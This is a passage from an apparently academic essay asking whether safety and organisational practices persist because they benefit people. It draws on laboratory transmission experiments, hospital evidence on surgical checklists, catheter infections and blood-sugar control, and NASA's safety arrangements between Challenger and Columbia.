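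Here a burden on the participants did affect which procedures lasted. Mental effort is the obvious burden, but complicated rules may also have caused more mistakes, so people may have dropped them partly because they missed the target more often. Ease explains why groups did not abandon easy procedures for harder ones, but a group kept one easy procedure instead of another because its members' predecessors had used it.

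The experiment may also help to explain what happens to burdensome safety practices. Participants simplified a procedure that they had to carry out themselves. If a hospital's double-check of drug doses is tedious, nurses have the same reason to simplify it, but the step they drop may be the one that protected the patient.

### Choices that paid differently

Baum and colleagues directly varied how much money groups could earn. Groups of four students at the University of California, Davis, solved anagrams, and before each one they had to agree whether to choose red or blue. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to sit through a time-out of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. The researchers ran six sessions with each length of time-out.

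The anagrams took about a minute each. At exactly one minute each, 12 minutes of red anagrams would earn each member $1.20. Blue anagrams would earn $1.50 with one-minute time-outs, $1.00 with two-minute ones and 75 cents with three-minute ones. Solving a blue anagram always paid more immediately than solving a red one, and most groups chose only blue for at least one early generation.

With three-minute time-outs, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute time-outs, groups generally preferred red, but two of them later swung sharply towards blue. With one-minute time-outs, groups leaned weakly towards blue and fluctuated a lot. Traditions therefore tended to favour the colour that earned more, but reliably only where the difference in earnings was large. The correlation between choosing red and earning more was 0.66 with three-minute time-outs and 0.28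 with two-minute ones. Because some anagrams took longer than others, smaller differences in earnings were also harder to notice, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the size of the difference mattered and how much its visibility did.

Members nearly always explained the choice to newcomers, and sometimes demonstrated it by choosing the worse colour once. They also passed on myths, such as that the time-outs lasted five minutes, so a false explanation could support the right choice. Myths made up about 10% of what newcomers heard in groups whose time-outs lasted two or three minutes, and 4% in groups whose time-outs lasted one minute.

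In pilot sessions, two groups kept choosing blue anagrams when red ones paid better. The experimenter eventually forced them to take some red anagrams, but the participants mostly failed to notice that no time-out followed, and went straight back to blue. They did so even though the task had only two options and choosing blue cost them money within minutes.

### When people cannot tell what pays

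Caldwell and Eve separated the size of a payoff from how predictable it seemed. They asked 100 people, in 20 chains of five, to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person first saw photographs of the two previous towers. The first person in each chain saw two towers that the experimenter had built, with either square or tripod bases. Builders earned £1 plus 50 pence for every 10 cm of height.

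Half the chains received only these instructions. Caldwell and Eve told the other half that each tower would undergo structural tests before anyone measured it, and that a collapse would reduce the payment. The experimenter ran no tests and just sat beside the finished tower for five minutes.

People who expected the tests copied their predecessors more closely. In their chains, but not in the others, the original design was still detectable in the third, fourth and fifth towers, whose builders had never seen the originals. Caldwell and Eve left out two chains from a science centre, where participants seemed to doubt the story about the tests, but including them did not change which results were significant.

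Uncertainty protected the worse design as well as the better one. Chains that began with the tripod built towers averaging 54 cm, compared with 39 cm for chains that began with the square design, a difference worth roughly 75 pence a person. Yet people copied the two designs about equally well. With so few chains, a modest tendency to drop the worse design could have gone undetected.

This seems to conflict with the anagram experiment, in which traditions were weakest where payoffs were hardest to see. But a group that tried the wrong colour lost only a few cents and could choose again, whereas a tower builder had one attempt. Safety managers are usually more like the tower builder. They can't drop a practice for a week as a test, because someone might die, so they have good reason to keep inherited practices when in doubt.

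A more recent experiment comes closer to removing a benefit. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), people passed messages about a fishing task down six generations. The best bait stayed the same in some groups and changed between generations in others. Groups whose best bait changed learned to pass on which fish to aim for, which remained useful. But they often also passed on advice about bait, which was probably out of date by the time anyone used it. Only the groups whose best bait stayed the same improved. Conditions never changed during one person's turn, so the bait advice had worked for everyone who gave it.

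*When the City Speaks*, a 2026 experiment on giving directions, also found that inherited habits survived a change of surroundings. Participants received directions written by others, and the wording of those directions predicted their own wording even after they moved to a different city layout. The experiment varied the surroundings but not the payoff, so it is better evidence of transmission than of how benefits affect persistence.

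### Offices, rules and lost reasons

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, again used the light in the dark room but changed how the setting was presented to participants. In one version, they only heard another person's judgement. In another, Zucker described the situation as an organisation, and in the most institutional version the other person also held an office in it. As the setting became more institutional, successive generations agreed more closely, and people maintained the judgement better over time and resisted attempts to change it more strongly.

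The description changed neither the light nor the pay for any particular answer, so the result is good evidence against Jacobs and Campbell's claim that a tradition needs some inherent value to last. How long a tradition lasts depends partly on who seems to endorse it. Participants may, however, have taken the office as a sign that its holder knew more about the light. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, describe an institutionalised structure as one that people take for granted as effective and necessary. On that definition, people believe the practice works and would keep believing it even if it did not, because they no longer check.

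*Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) shows how people can lose the information they would need for checking. Participants read that a certain berry was poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks, then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next participants read only those messages and wrote their own, for four generations of about 90 people. Other versions used dangerous rivers, trees, bushes and caves.

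Over the generations, more messages gave an instruction ("Don't eat the purple berries") without a reason. Average agreement that eating the berries was forbidden rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a six-point scale, although the original text had mentioned only danger. In a version where Glerks found the berries "icky", agreement that eating them was unsafe rose from 2.7 to 4.6. When the original text gave a rule without a reason, some participants assumed that the berries must be dangerous and passed that on as a fact.

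People following the rule assumed that it must exist because of some danger, which is the same inference that Elster criticised in social scientists. In a workplace, this process could leave staff with a plausible new reason for a safety check whose original hazard nobody remembers. Partington and colleagues point out that forgetting the reason can also make a rule easier to overturn, whether or not it is still useful. Their participants only wrote messages and answered questions, so the experiment does not show how long anyone would obey such a rule if obeying it took effort.

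### What these experiments say about benefits

The table separates experiments that changed what participants stood to gain from those that changed only the tradition or its social setting.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Did the participants' gains or costs differ? | What lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Campbell | Number of members and plants | No | Little clear difference |
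| MacNeil and Sherif | How far the tradition was from newcomers' own impressions | No | The less extreme judgement |
| Weick and Gilfillan | How complicated the procedure was | Yes, in effort | The easy procedure |
| Zucker | How institutional the setting seemed | No | Judgements in the more institutional settings |
| Baum and colleagues | Length of the time-out | Yes, in money | The better-paying colour, mainly where the difference was large |
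| Caldwell and Eve | Whether the payoff seemed predictable | No, only beliefs about them | Both designs, where the payoff seemed unpredictable |

The anagram experiment is the best evidence here for a functional explanation. The experimenters set the payoffs, so a well-run group could not have picked better payoffs for itself, which removes the main confound in studies of real organisations. The feedback is also visible, because members saw what they earned, discussed it and changed their choice. However, these groups did not begin with a tradition, so the experiment shows that benefits help determine which tradition a group settles on, but gives only indirect evidence that an established tradition would end if its benefit did. Baum and colleagues mention that they could have removed the time-out midway, but they did not.

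Zucker's result does not refute functional explanation, but it does show that a tradition can last longer without becoming any more beneficial.

### From four people to an organisation

Turnover in these groups was fast and complete, since four replacements remove every founder from a group of four. A ward with 20 nurses that loses four a year takes five years to reach 20 departures, and if nurses leave regardless of seniority, about a third of the original staff will still be there (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Those veterans can correct newcomers and are also likely to carry on as before, since *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* (2021) notes that people in such experiments mostly stick with what they were already doing. Useless practices may therefore fade more slowly in organisations than in the laboratory.

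Organisations also have people with a stake in the tradition. *Tradition in Organizations*, a research review, calls them "custodians" and recommends studying their interests and power. A safety department can retrain staff who skip a step, whereas participants in the dark room had no reason to defend the 15-inch estimate. In the mathematical model of *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024), groups keep arbitrary traditions when their members reinforce them, but copying the most beneficial behaviour preserves differences between groups only where those differences are useful. Laboratory experiments can include differences in power too. Baum and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Chester Insko and others in which three "villages" of four people made and traded origami. One village had more power than the others, and veterans told newcomers about strikes and sabotage.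 The study focused on how the villages came to differ, not on whether a protective practice lasted.

Feedback in the laboratory was quick. An anagram group could see about a dozen payments in one generation, but several groups still struggled to work out which colour paid better. The tower experiment is a better guide to practices that prevent rare accidents, and it suggests people will copy what they inherit whether it is good or bad.

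The most important difference is that nobody in these experiments depended on the tradition for protection. Any benefit went to the people who performed it, so Gouldner's question of what beneficiaries give back did not arise. Practices that protect other people may be harder to sustain. *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* (2015) cites earlier evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones. On the other hand, a nurse may care a great deal about a patient, while MacNeil and Sherif's students only wanted to do well at a trivial task. MacNeil and Sherif warn that attitudes people are deeply involved in, such as religious ones, can last for generations after they stop being useful.

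A replacement experiment could come closer to safety work. Each inspecting group would check parts for a second group, and only the second group would lose money when a faulty part got through. Halfway through, the experimenter would secretly stop supplying faulty parts to some of the inspecting groups, while continuing to replace members. Half of the inspecting groups would hear how the second group was doing. If the benefit to the second group sustains inspection, inspectors who hear the results should cut back once there are no more faults to find, but continue where faults still occur. If they cut back just as much where faults still occur, the effort of inspecting is the more likely reason.

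## Hospital safety practices: does persistence follow benefit?

Hospitals come closer than most organisations to the conditions in the invented study of 400 factories. Hundreds of hospitals run the same practice, many record whether staff carry it out, and they already count deaths and infections. These harms are fairly common, so researchers can often see within months whether a practice prevents them.

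Three practices make a useful comparison because the evidence for them differs. The surgical checklist looked very effective in its first large study and much less so in some later ones. In Michigan, infections fell sharply after a programme to prevent them and stayed low for years. Tight control of patients' blood sugar seemed to save lives until 2009, when a large trial linked it to more deaths. If hospitals keep practices because patients benefit, the Michigan programme should have lasted, tight blood-sugar control should have faded after 2009, and each hospital's use of the checklist should have depended on how well it worked there.

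### The checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested WHO's checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

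The study had no control group. It also provides almost no evidence about persistence, because data collection resumed in the checklist's first week of use and lasted at most about six months at any hospital. Haynes and colleagues left it to later research to determine how long the effect lasts.

It is also unclear how the checklist helped. Researchers recorded whether teams took six basic precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Teams took all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after. But one hospital stayed at 94%, and its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Another hospital did not take all six for any patient in either period, yet its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. It had improved greatly on some of the six, giving antibiotics on time to 96% of patients, up from 30%. Teams may also have benefited from introducing themselves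 and talking through the operation, or may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although the presence of an observer in the room did not account for the improvement.

A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist's introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which rules out a reduction close to the halving in the first study but is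 compatible with a modest benefit.

Other national results differ. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. Ramsay and colleagues associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery, and saw no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, includes a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between countries' use of the checklist and their death rates.

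A hospital could hardly tell from its own records whether the checklist reduces deaths. Suppose the checklist cuts the death rate by a fifth, from 0.71% to 0.57%. A hospital would need about 49,000 operations before the change and as many after it to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for rare accidents. The median hospital in Ontario performed 654 operations in three months, so it would need roughly 19 years of records before the change and another 19 after it.

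### Ticked forms and spoken checks

The checklist has persisted in Ontario. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period up to June 2013. Almost all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013.

The hospitals reported these figures themselves. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, expressed doubts about them in remarks that The Hospitalist published under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Direct observation elsewhere supports his doubts. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist: More than Checking a Box*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that had recorded 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. No team completed every item, and the average was 4 out of 13. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient's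 name and the procedure, but performed most of the other checks less than half the time.

*Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room* (Russ and colleagues, 2015) reports observations of operations in English hospitals, where a national alert had required the checklist since 2010. Team members were absent from the time-out in more than 40% of cases, and teams failed to pause or concentrate in more than 70%. Teams skipped the final check, before the patient leaves the room, in 39% of cases. The reasons for such gaps probably vary. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, a hospital audit, cites earlier work in which the most common barrier was resistance from individuals, especially senior doctors. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* found that compliance differed between surgical specialties.

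These observations show that the forms did not match what teams actually did, but they do not show that the checks got worse over time. Nobody had observed the same teams when the checklist was new, so some may have started with careful checks and later shortened them, while others may never have done them properly.

The gap might also explain Ontario's disappointing results. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams fully completed it, but did not fall for patients whose teams completed only part or none of it. That comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time to complete it. Urbach and colleagues accept that this kind of selection probably explains much of the poor result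 where teams skipped the checklist.

In Ontario, reported use did not vary with benefit. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, when chance alone would produce two or three of each among 101 hospitals. Yet nearly all the hospitals reported nearly perfect use. The reporting rule explains this better than the benefit does. Urbach and colleagues say that hospitals introduced checklists in response to the ministry's plan, and 37 of the 101 started in April 2010. A ticked form counted as use in the public figures, even if no one in the room had listened.

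Professional belief could also support the checklist. Surgeons and nurses may use it because they have heard about the results from the eight hospitals. They would then be responding to a benefit, though one measured elsewhere, and their belief should weaken if the evidence for that benefit weakens. The Ontario compliance figures end in June 2013, nine months before the Ontario study was published, so they cannot show whether its findings changed anyone's mind.

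### Michigan's programme against catheter infections

Patients in intensive care often have a central venous catheter, a tube that delivers drugs into a large vein. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood and cause fatal infections. In 2003 Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and Michigan's hospital association began a programme to prevent these infections. They asked doctors to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile drapes and clothing, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. Nurses used a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Each unit received regular reports of its infection rate.

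Pronovost and colleagues published the first results, from 103 ICUs, in 2006. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes their finding that the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. *Sustaining Reductions in Catheter Related Bloodstream Infections in Michigan Intensive Care Units* (2010), by the same group, reports a mean rate of 1.1 after 34 to 36 months in 90 of the original units.

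This benefit was large enough for staff to notice. A unit with 2,000 catheter-days a year and average rates would have gone from about 15 infections a year to 3. Staff regularly saw their infection numbers. During the later period, researchers told units to keep collecting these numbers, report them to the people responsible, and teach the programme to new staff. So the programme had the kind of feedback that a functional explanation requires, even though patients had no part in it.

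Pronovost and colleagues measured infections, though, but not how often doctors followed the five steps. In Ontario, researchers could see that the form had lasted but not whether staff still did the checks. For Michigan, we have to infer from the continued low infection rates that doctors kept following the steps. That inference is reasonable, but better equipment or greater general care might have kept infections low instead. Thirteen units were also missing from the later Michigan study. If any dropped out because the programme did little for them, they would be the most informative units for testing whether benefit sustained it.

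Small programmes can look less durable than they are, because a single infection can change whether a year counts as a success. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* describes one unit that had four infections in the year before it trained its staff, none in the first year afterwards, and one in each of the next three years. The study concludes that the improvement did not last, because the later years did not differ significantly from the first. But over the four years after training, the unit had three infections in 5,915 patient-days, or 0.5 per 1,000, compared with 3.4 per 1,000 before.

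### Why Michigan's infections stayed low

Several people who knew the programme well, including Pronovost, disagreed with the popular account, which credits a simple checklist. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that hospitals joined partly because other hospitals were joining, and that regular meetings and calls made the units into a community whose members did not want to let each other down. The programme also persuaded staff that they could prevent infections, which many had regarded as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Infection data put pressure on units with poor results. On this account, staff responded both to the benefit and to what their peers would think of them.

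*Explaining Michigan* offers a theory developed after the programme had succeeded, with no similar but unsuccessful programme for comparison. An English attempt to repeat the programme provides a better comparison. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *"Matching Michigan"*, introduced it to groups of ICUs in stages. Over 20 months, the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But the decline did not speed up after units received their training, and infections acquired before patients reached intensive care fell at the same time. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals were already under strong pressure to reduce infections of all kinds.

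The Michigan study had no control group, so a wider trend could have contributed to the fall in infections there too, although the fall was steep. Measuring infections may also help reduce them. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters*, which drew on French intensive-care experts, suggests that infections fall when a unit belongs to a surveillance network, and cites two studies in which they did. If counting infections and comparing the counts makes staff more careful, units could have kept their rates low even if some of the five steps did nothing.

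Money and rules are weaker explanations for the first three years. Infection rates stayed low after the federal grant that paid for the research ended in 2005, although the hospital association kept running the programme. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, did not stop paying hospitals extra to treat these infections until October 2008, after the three-year follow-up. From then on, hospitals also had a financial reason to prevent them.

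Michigan is therefore the case that best fits the functional claim. The benefit was large and visible, and people acted on the figures that showed it. But rates fell so widely that the programme failed in too few units for us to tell whether failure would have led them to drop it. Peer pressure could also have sustained the programme wherever other hospitals were watching.

### Tight blood-sugar control before 2009

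Blood sugar often rises in seriously ill people, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether lowering it to normal with insulin would help. Nurses aimed for 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which required frequent blood tests and insulin adjustments. Deaths in hospital fell by 34%.

The result came from a single surgical ICU where staff knew which treatment each patient was receiving. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009) notes that this unit had one nurse per patient, while most American ICUs had one for every two. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical-care organisations nevertheless pushed hard for early adoption in surgical and medical ICUs, and the Leuven team could not repeat its result in its own medical unit. The Society of Hospital Medicine saw a pattern of large organisations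 turning one striking result into a quality measure, which forces hospitals to adopt a practice before anyone has confirmed that it works.

Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) reported a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*. They randomly assigned 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals, most of them in Australia and New Zealand, to a tight blood sugar target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a looser limit of 180. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the tight target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. The tight target therefore led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severely low blood sugar, which can damage the brain, occurred in 6.8% of patients with the tight target and 0.5% of the others.

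Later evidence has weakened the claim that tight control increases deaths. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual records from 20 trials and more than 14,000 patients. Death rates were nearly equal, at 27.3% with tight control and 26.8% without, but tight control more than tripled the risk of severely low blood sugar. The analysis found no group of patients who benefited. So after 2009 hospitals had good evidence that the practice was useless or harmful, and it also took up a lot of nurses' time.

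### What hospitals did after the trial

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, examined records of 353,464 patients in 113 American ICUs from 2001 to 2012. They counted a patient as tightly controlled if the most extreme blood-sugar reading of the first day was between 80 and 110 mg/dL. Before the Leuven result, 17.2% of patients were in this range. Afterwards the share grew by a relative 1.7% every three months, which over seven years would bring it to a little more than a quarter of patients.

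After NICE-SUGAR the share stopped growing, but it did not fall. If units had abandoned tight control as slowly as they had adopted it, the share would have dropped by about a fifth over the almost four years of follow-up. The study could detect the rise, so it could probably have detected a fall of that size. Units had adopted tight control in response to evidence of benefit, but they apparently did not abandon it when better evidence contradicted that benefit.

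The proportion of patients with low blood sugar (below 70 mg/dL) did drop immediately, by 22%. Doctors and nurses may have kept their target but taken more care not to overshoot it, which would mean they responded to the harm without giving up the practice.

In *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013) studied 176,505 patients in 49 ICUs and concluded that none of the units practised tight control before or after the trial. Average first-day blood sugar rose only from about 143 to 145 mg/dL, yet low blood sugar, by practically the same definition, became 14% less common there too. Part of the American improvement may therefore reflect growing caution about insulin in general and have little to do with tight control.

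First-day blood sugar is also an imperfect sign of a unit's target. Some patients have normal levels without treatment and would stay in the tight range after the unit changed its target, which would hide some abandonment. Asking units what they practise is no better. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65% of ICUs believed they practised tight control in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but only 6% of those patients had blood sugar in the tight range. Many of those units had a policy they were not achieving, a form of decoupling that required no intention to deceive.

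Official advice changed faster than bedside care. According to *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a position statement from the Brazilian Diabetes Society, two American professional bodies changed their recommended target for critically ill patients in 2009, the year of the trial. The *Society of Critical Care Medicine Guidelines on Glycemic Control* (2024) still advised against intensive targets. Intensive blood sugar control seems to have continued after the professional bodies withdrew their support, whereas in Ontario the requirement remained while the activity it called for was in doubt.

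The American data are therefore evidence against the strong form of the functional claim, in which a practice fades once people learn that it does not help. A mandate does not easily explain the data either, at least after 2009, unless hospitals kept old quality measures that the national bodies no longer supported. Professional habit fits better, because units had spent seven years writing insulin protocols and training nurses to follow them, and the protocols stayed in force unless someone changed them. But blood sugar records cannot distinguish habit from conviction, and a unit could also have continued because its doctors trusted the Leuven result or thought that their own nurses controlled insulin more safely than those in the trial.

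### Practices that doctors have given up

The blood-sugar study was part of Niven's doctoral thesis, *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (2015), on how hospitals stop using practices that are ineffective or do more harm than good. Niven also reviewed 109 publications on attempts to end such practices. The most common approach, publishing the research and waiting for doctors to change, was the least successful. He then looked at intensive-care findings that researchers had later tried to replicate. New results reversed 35 of them (49%), including 21 about practices that had originally seemed beneficial. Hospitals therefore often have to decide whether to drop a practice that research once supported.

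Doctors sometimes do drop a practice when evidence suggests it doesn't help. For years, doctors in American ICUs threaded a catheter through the heart into the pulmonary artery to monitor very sick patients. An observational study in 1996 linked the catheter to more deaths. Wiener and Welch (2007), in *Trends in the Use of the Pulmonary Artery Catheter in the United States, 1993–2004*, found that the catheter's use fell by 65% over those years, from 5.66 to 1.99 per 1,000 medical admissions, and that the decline steepened after the 1996 study. Later randomised trials found no benefit from the catheter. Doctors also had a growing number of less invasive ways to get similar information, so some of the decline may reflect a switch to those methods.

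Hormone therapy after the menopause changed much faster. Many women took it partly hoping to prevent heart disease. In July 2002, a large trial of combined oestrogen and progestin found more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers among women who took it. *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford, 2004) found that American prescriptions for Prempro, the combination used in the trial, fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003.

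Women taking hormones could read about the trial in a newspaper and stop the next day, whereas a sedated patient in intensive care cannot refuse an insulin target. But patient choice does not explain the difference between tight blood-sugar control and the pulmonary artery catheter, since catheter patients were just as ill. Another possible explanation is that a doctor has to decide to insert a catheter each time, and each decision is a chance to recall the unfavourable evidence. Tight control usually runs on a standing protocol, which nurses follow until someone rewrites it. If this explains the difference, units that make doctors choose a target for every new patient should have abandoned tight control sooner than units with a standing protocol.

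## Organisational conditions that sustain or erode safety practices

If a standing protocol can keep a useless treatment going for years, how an organisation runs may matter as much to a practice's persistence as its effectiveness does. For decades, researchers have studied conditions such as funding, staff turnover and managers' support, but mostly in programmes to raise productivity or improve health care rather than prevent accidents.

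### Degrees of institutionalisation

Goodman and Dean define an institutionalised act as one that two or more people perform, that persists over time, and that exists as a social fact, meaning that it does not depend on any particular individual. Acts can meet this definition to different degrees, which they judge by five facets. Suppose a hospital asks its nurses to repeat every spoken drug order back to the doctor:

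1. Knowledge: the nurses know how to read an order back and what should happen next.
2. Performance: they do it.
3. Preference: they are content to do it.
4. Norms: they know that their colleagues do it too, and agree that it is proper.
5. Values: they share a more general belief, such as that a nurse should question a doctor who may be wrong.

Goodman and Dean expect the facets to develop in this order, and call an act institutionalised only once norms or values support it. For example, a nurse who reads orders back only when a supervisor is listening has not progressed beyond performance.

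Five processes affect whether a practice moves up or down this scale. Socialisation teaches the practice to newcomers and reminds everyone else of it. Commitment is strongest when people choose the practice freely and in public. Reward allocation determines what people get for performing it. Diffusion spreads it to neighbouring departments, which might otherwise work against it. Sensing and recalibration means checking whether people still perform the practice and correcting any decline.

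To develop these ideas, Goodman and Dean visited nine organisations four or five years into large programmes, such as self-managing work groups and a productivity bonus, and did 25 to 30 hours of interviews at each. All the programmes had gone well for a time. But at five of the organisations, fewer than a third of the people interviewed were performing the new behaviours when Goodman and Dean visited, and only two of the nine programmes had become moderately or highly institutionalised.

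All nine organisations had trained their original staff thoroughly, but none gave newcomers comparable training. In the three most institutionalised programmes, newcomers could hardly avoid learning anyway. At one, for example, everybody attended a monthly meeting about the bonus. These three also linked rewards more closely to the new behaviours. Most of the organisations had no way of noticing when people stopped practising those behaviours.

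Goodman and Dean present these patterns as untested hypotheses. They derive about 18 hypotheses from nine cases, and they use the same interviews to rate both the programmes' persistence and its possible causes. A monthly bonus also gives people regular evidence that a programme is working, which a practice that prevents explosions cannot do.

### What later reviews measured

In *Built to last*, Zurynski, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reviewed 124 studies of what helped or hindered health-care programmes after their initial funding, training or set-up had ended, or over repeated visits. Some studies checked whether staff still delivered the programme or it still had funding, while others collected people's views of its sustainability. Only 29 studies covered programmes that had lasted five years or more, and 16 of those defined sustainability. Eight studies reported on programmes that had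 stopped.

The reviewers rated 84 of the studies as high quality, 35 as moderate and five as low. But 52 of the studies were purely qualitative, and a well-conducted set of interviews can be rated high quality even if it cannot show what caused a programme to last. Experiments are scarce. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies* searched for randomised trials of ways to sustain programmes against chronic disease and found three, two of which had results that favoured the strategies tested.

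Definitions of sustainment also affect how many programmes seem to last. *Rates of sustainment in the Universal Stages of Implementation Completion* found that 37.1% of community programmes that had successfully started were sustained, or 25.1% on a stricter definition involving competence. Across all sites in the combined sample, the rates were 6.8% and 4.4%. In a study by Bond and colleagues, which Zurynski and colleagues include, 18 of 49 American mental-health sites dropped a practice within six years, and eight more dropped it and later restarted it.

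We cannot test the functional claim if we count a programme that fails to help patients as one that did not last, because benefit and persistence will then go together by definition. Pomey and colleagues, for example, studied efforts to shorten waiting times at five Canadian health organisations, and judged one effort unsustainable because it had not brought waits below 26 weeks.

Of the 124 studies, 61 mentioned leadership as a help or hindrance, 50 mentioned staffing or turnover, and 37 mentioned how well the programme fitted its setting. Another 37 mentioned money within the organisation and 26 mentioned outside funding, with some overlap. These figures reflect how often researchers noticed a condition, not how much difference it made, and a manager's departure is easier to notice than a slow loss of interest.

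### Money, people and fit

A safety practice that shares a budget with production competes against spending that shows results sooner. A protected budget, which managers cannot move to other uses, removes this competition. According to Zurynski and colleagues, programmes that relied heavily on temporary outside funding were harder to sustain, especially when there was no plan to replace it. But funding doesn't always determine whether a programme lasts. Michigan's catheter programme outlasted its federal grant. Two of six Ugandan clinics that researchers selected for comparison failed to sustain an HIV treatment programme despite donor support, partly because free treatment conflicted with the clinics' aim of making a profit.

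Turnover removes people who know a practice and makes it easier for those who stay to skip it. Goodman and Dean explain the second effect using the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea of a threshold. If 18 of a ward's 20 nurses read drug orders back, the other two stand out. If untrained newcomers replace six of the 18, only 12 nurses still do it. Skipping it then attracts less attention, so some of the 12 may stop too.

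Good training can prevent this. *Systematic Review of Organizational Strategies to Promote the Sustainability and Scale-Up* describes a nationwide youth mental-health programme in which trained therapists taught the next trainees. After 20 years, only 64% of the certified therapists still practised the method, but fidelity to the method lasted through seven generations of training.

A sponsor is the manager who starts a programme, defends it and finds resources for it. In Goodman and Dean's study, the original sponsor was still present at the four organisations with the most institutionalised programmes and had left the other five. If sponsors made no difference, a split this clear would occur about once in 126 times. But one such pattern is less surprising when about 18 hypotheses are being considered, and some sponsors may have left because their programmes were already failing. A reform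 at the US State Department is clearer evidence because the order of events is known. The changes lasted for years, until the political appointee behind them left and an unsympathetic administration let the department return to its old structure.

A safety practice can continue after the leader who backed it has left. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, retired in 1982, and the programme's strict safety rules remained in force. The programme records the reason for every technical requirement, and each director serves for at least eight years, so a successor has both a written explanation and time to learn.

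Practices that fit ordinary tasks take less effort each time they are carried out. At hospitals in Ghana, on-site eye consultations were more likely to become routine than outreach visits, which matched the hospitals' mandate less well. In Norway, a pathology department still used a standard electronic form for 91.8% of its bowel-cancer reports after five years. The form was clear and simple, but it also had national funding and the support of senior staff, so we cannot attribute its continued use to fit alone. Practices that fit poorly can also last, as when audits kept the five overlapping safety inductions going.

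### NASA from Challenger to Columbia

After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up the office in July 1986. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the design of NASA's safety arrangements with how they worked in practice.

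| Arrangement | What it promised | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters safety office | Authority over safety across NASA, as the commission had recommended | It had no direct authority, and safety work elsewhere depended on other programmes and centres for money |
| Stop-work rule | Any employee could halt an operation at a hint of trouble | NASA's account of this rule did not reflect reality |
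| Anonymous reporting | Staff could safely raise concerns | Dissenting opinions had difficulty reaching senior managers |
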